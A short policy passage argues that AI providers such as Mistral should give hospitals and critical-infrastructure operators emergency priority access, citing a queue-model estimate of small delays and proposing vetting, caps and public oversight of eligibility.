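Mistral intends its priority tier for "real-time and business-critical workloads", which describes commercial importance. A hospital restoring its systems during a cyberattack has a better claim to go first than most businesses, and letting it do so could delay others very little. If 1% of requests in the queue model have priority, they wait 0.9 seconds, and the rest wait only a tenth of a second longer than they would if no requests had priority.

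That result depends on keeping the group small. If every hospital employee's requests counted as urgent, or every company could declare an emergency, the tier would fill up with ordinary work. Providers could approve hospitals, emergency services and operators of critical infrastructure in advance, then require someone at the organization to declare each emergency. A cap would limit the damage from false declarations.

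A provider shouldn't choose these organisations alone, because it would have a reason to favour its largest customers. A public body could set the criteria, and providers could report how often each organisation used its priority. The Vanderbilt proposal would need an explicit exception for this priority, since a hospital that goes first without paying extra gets a preference over other customers on the same plan.
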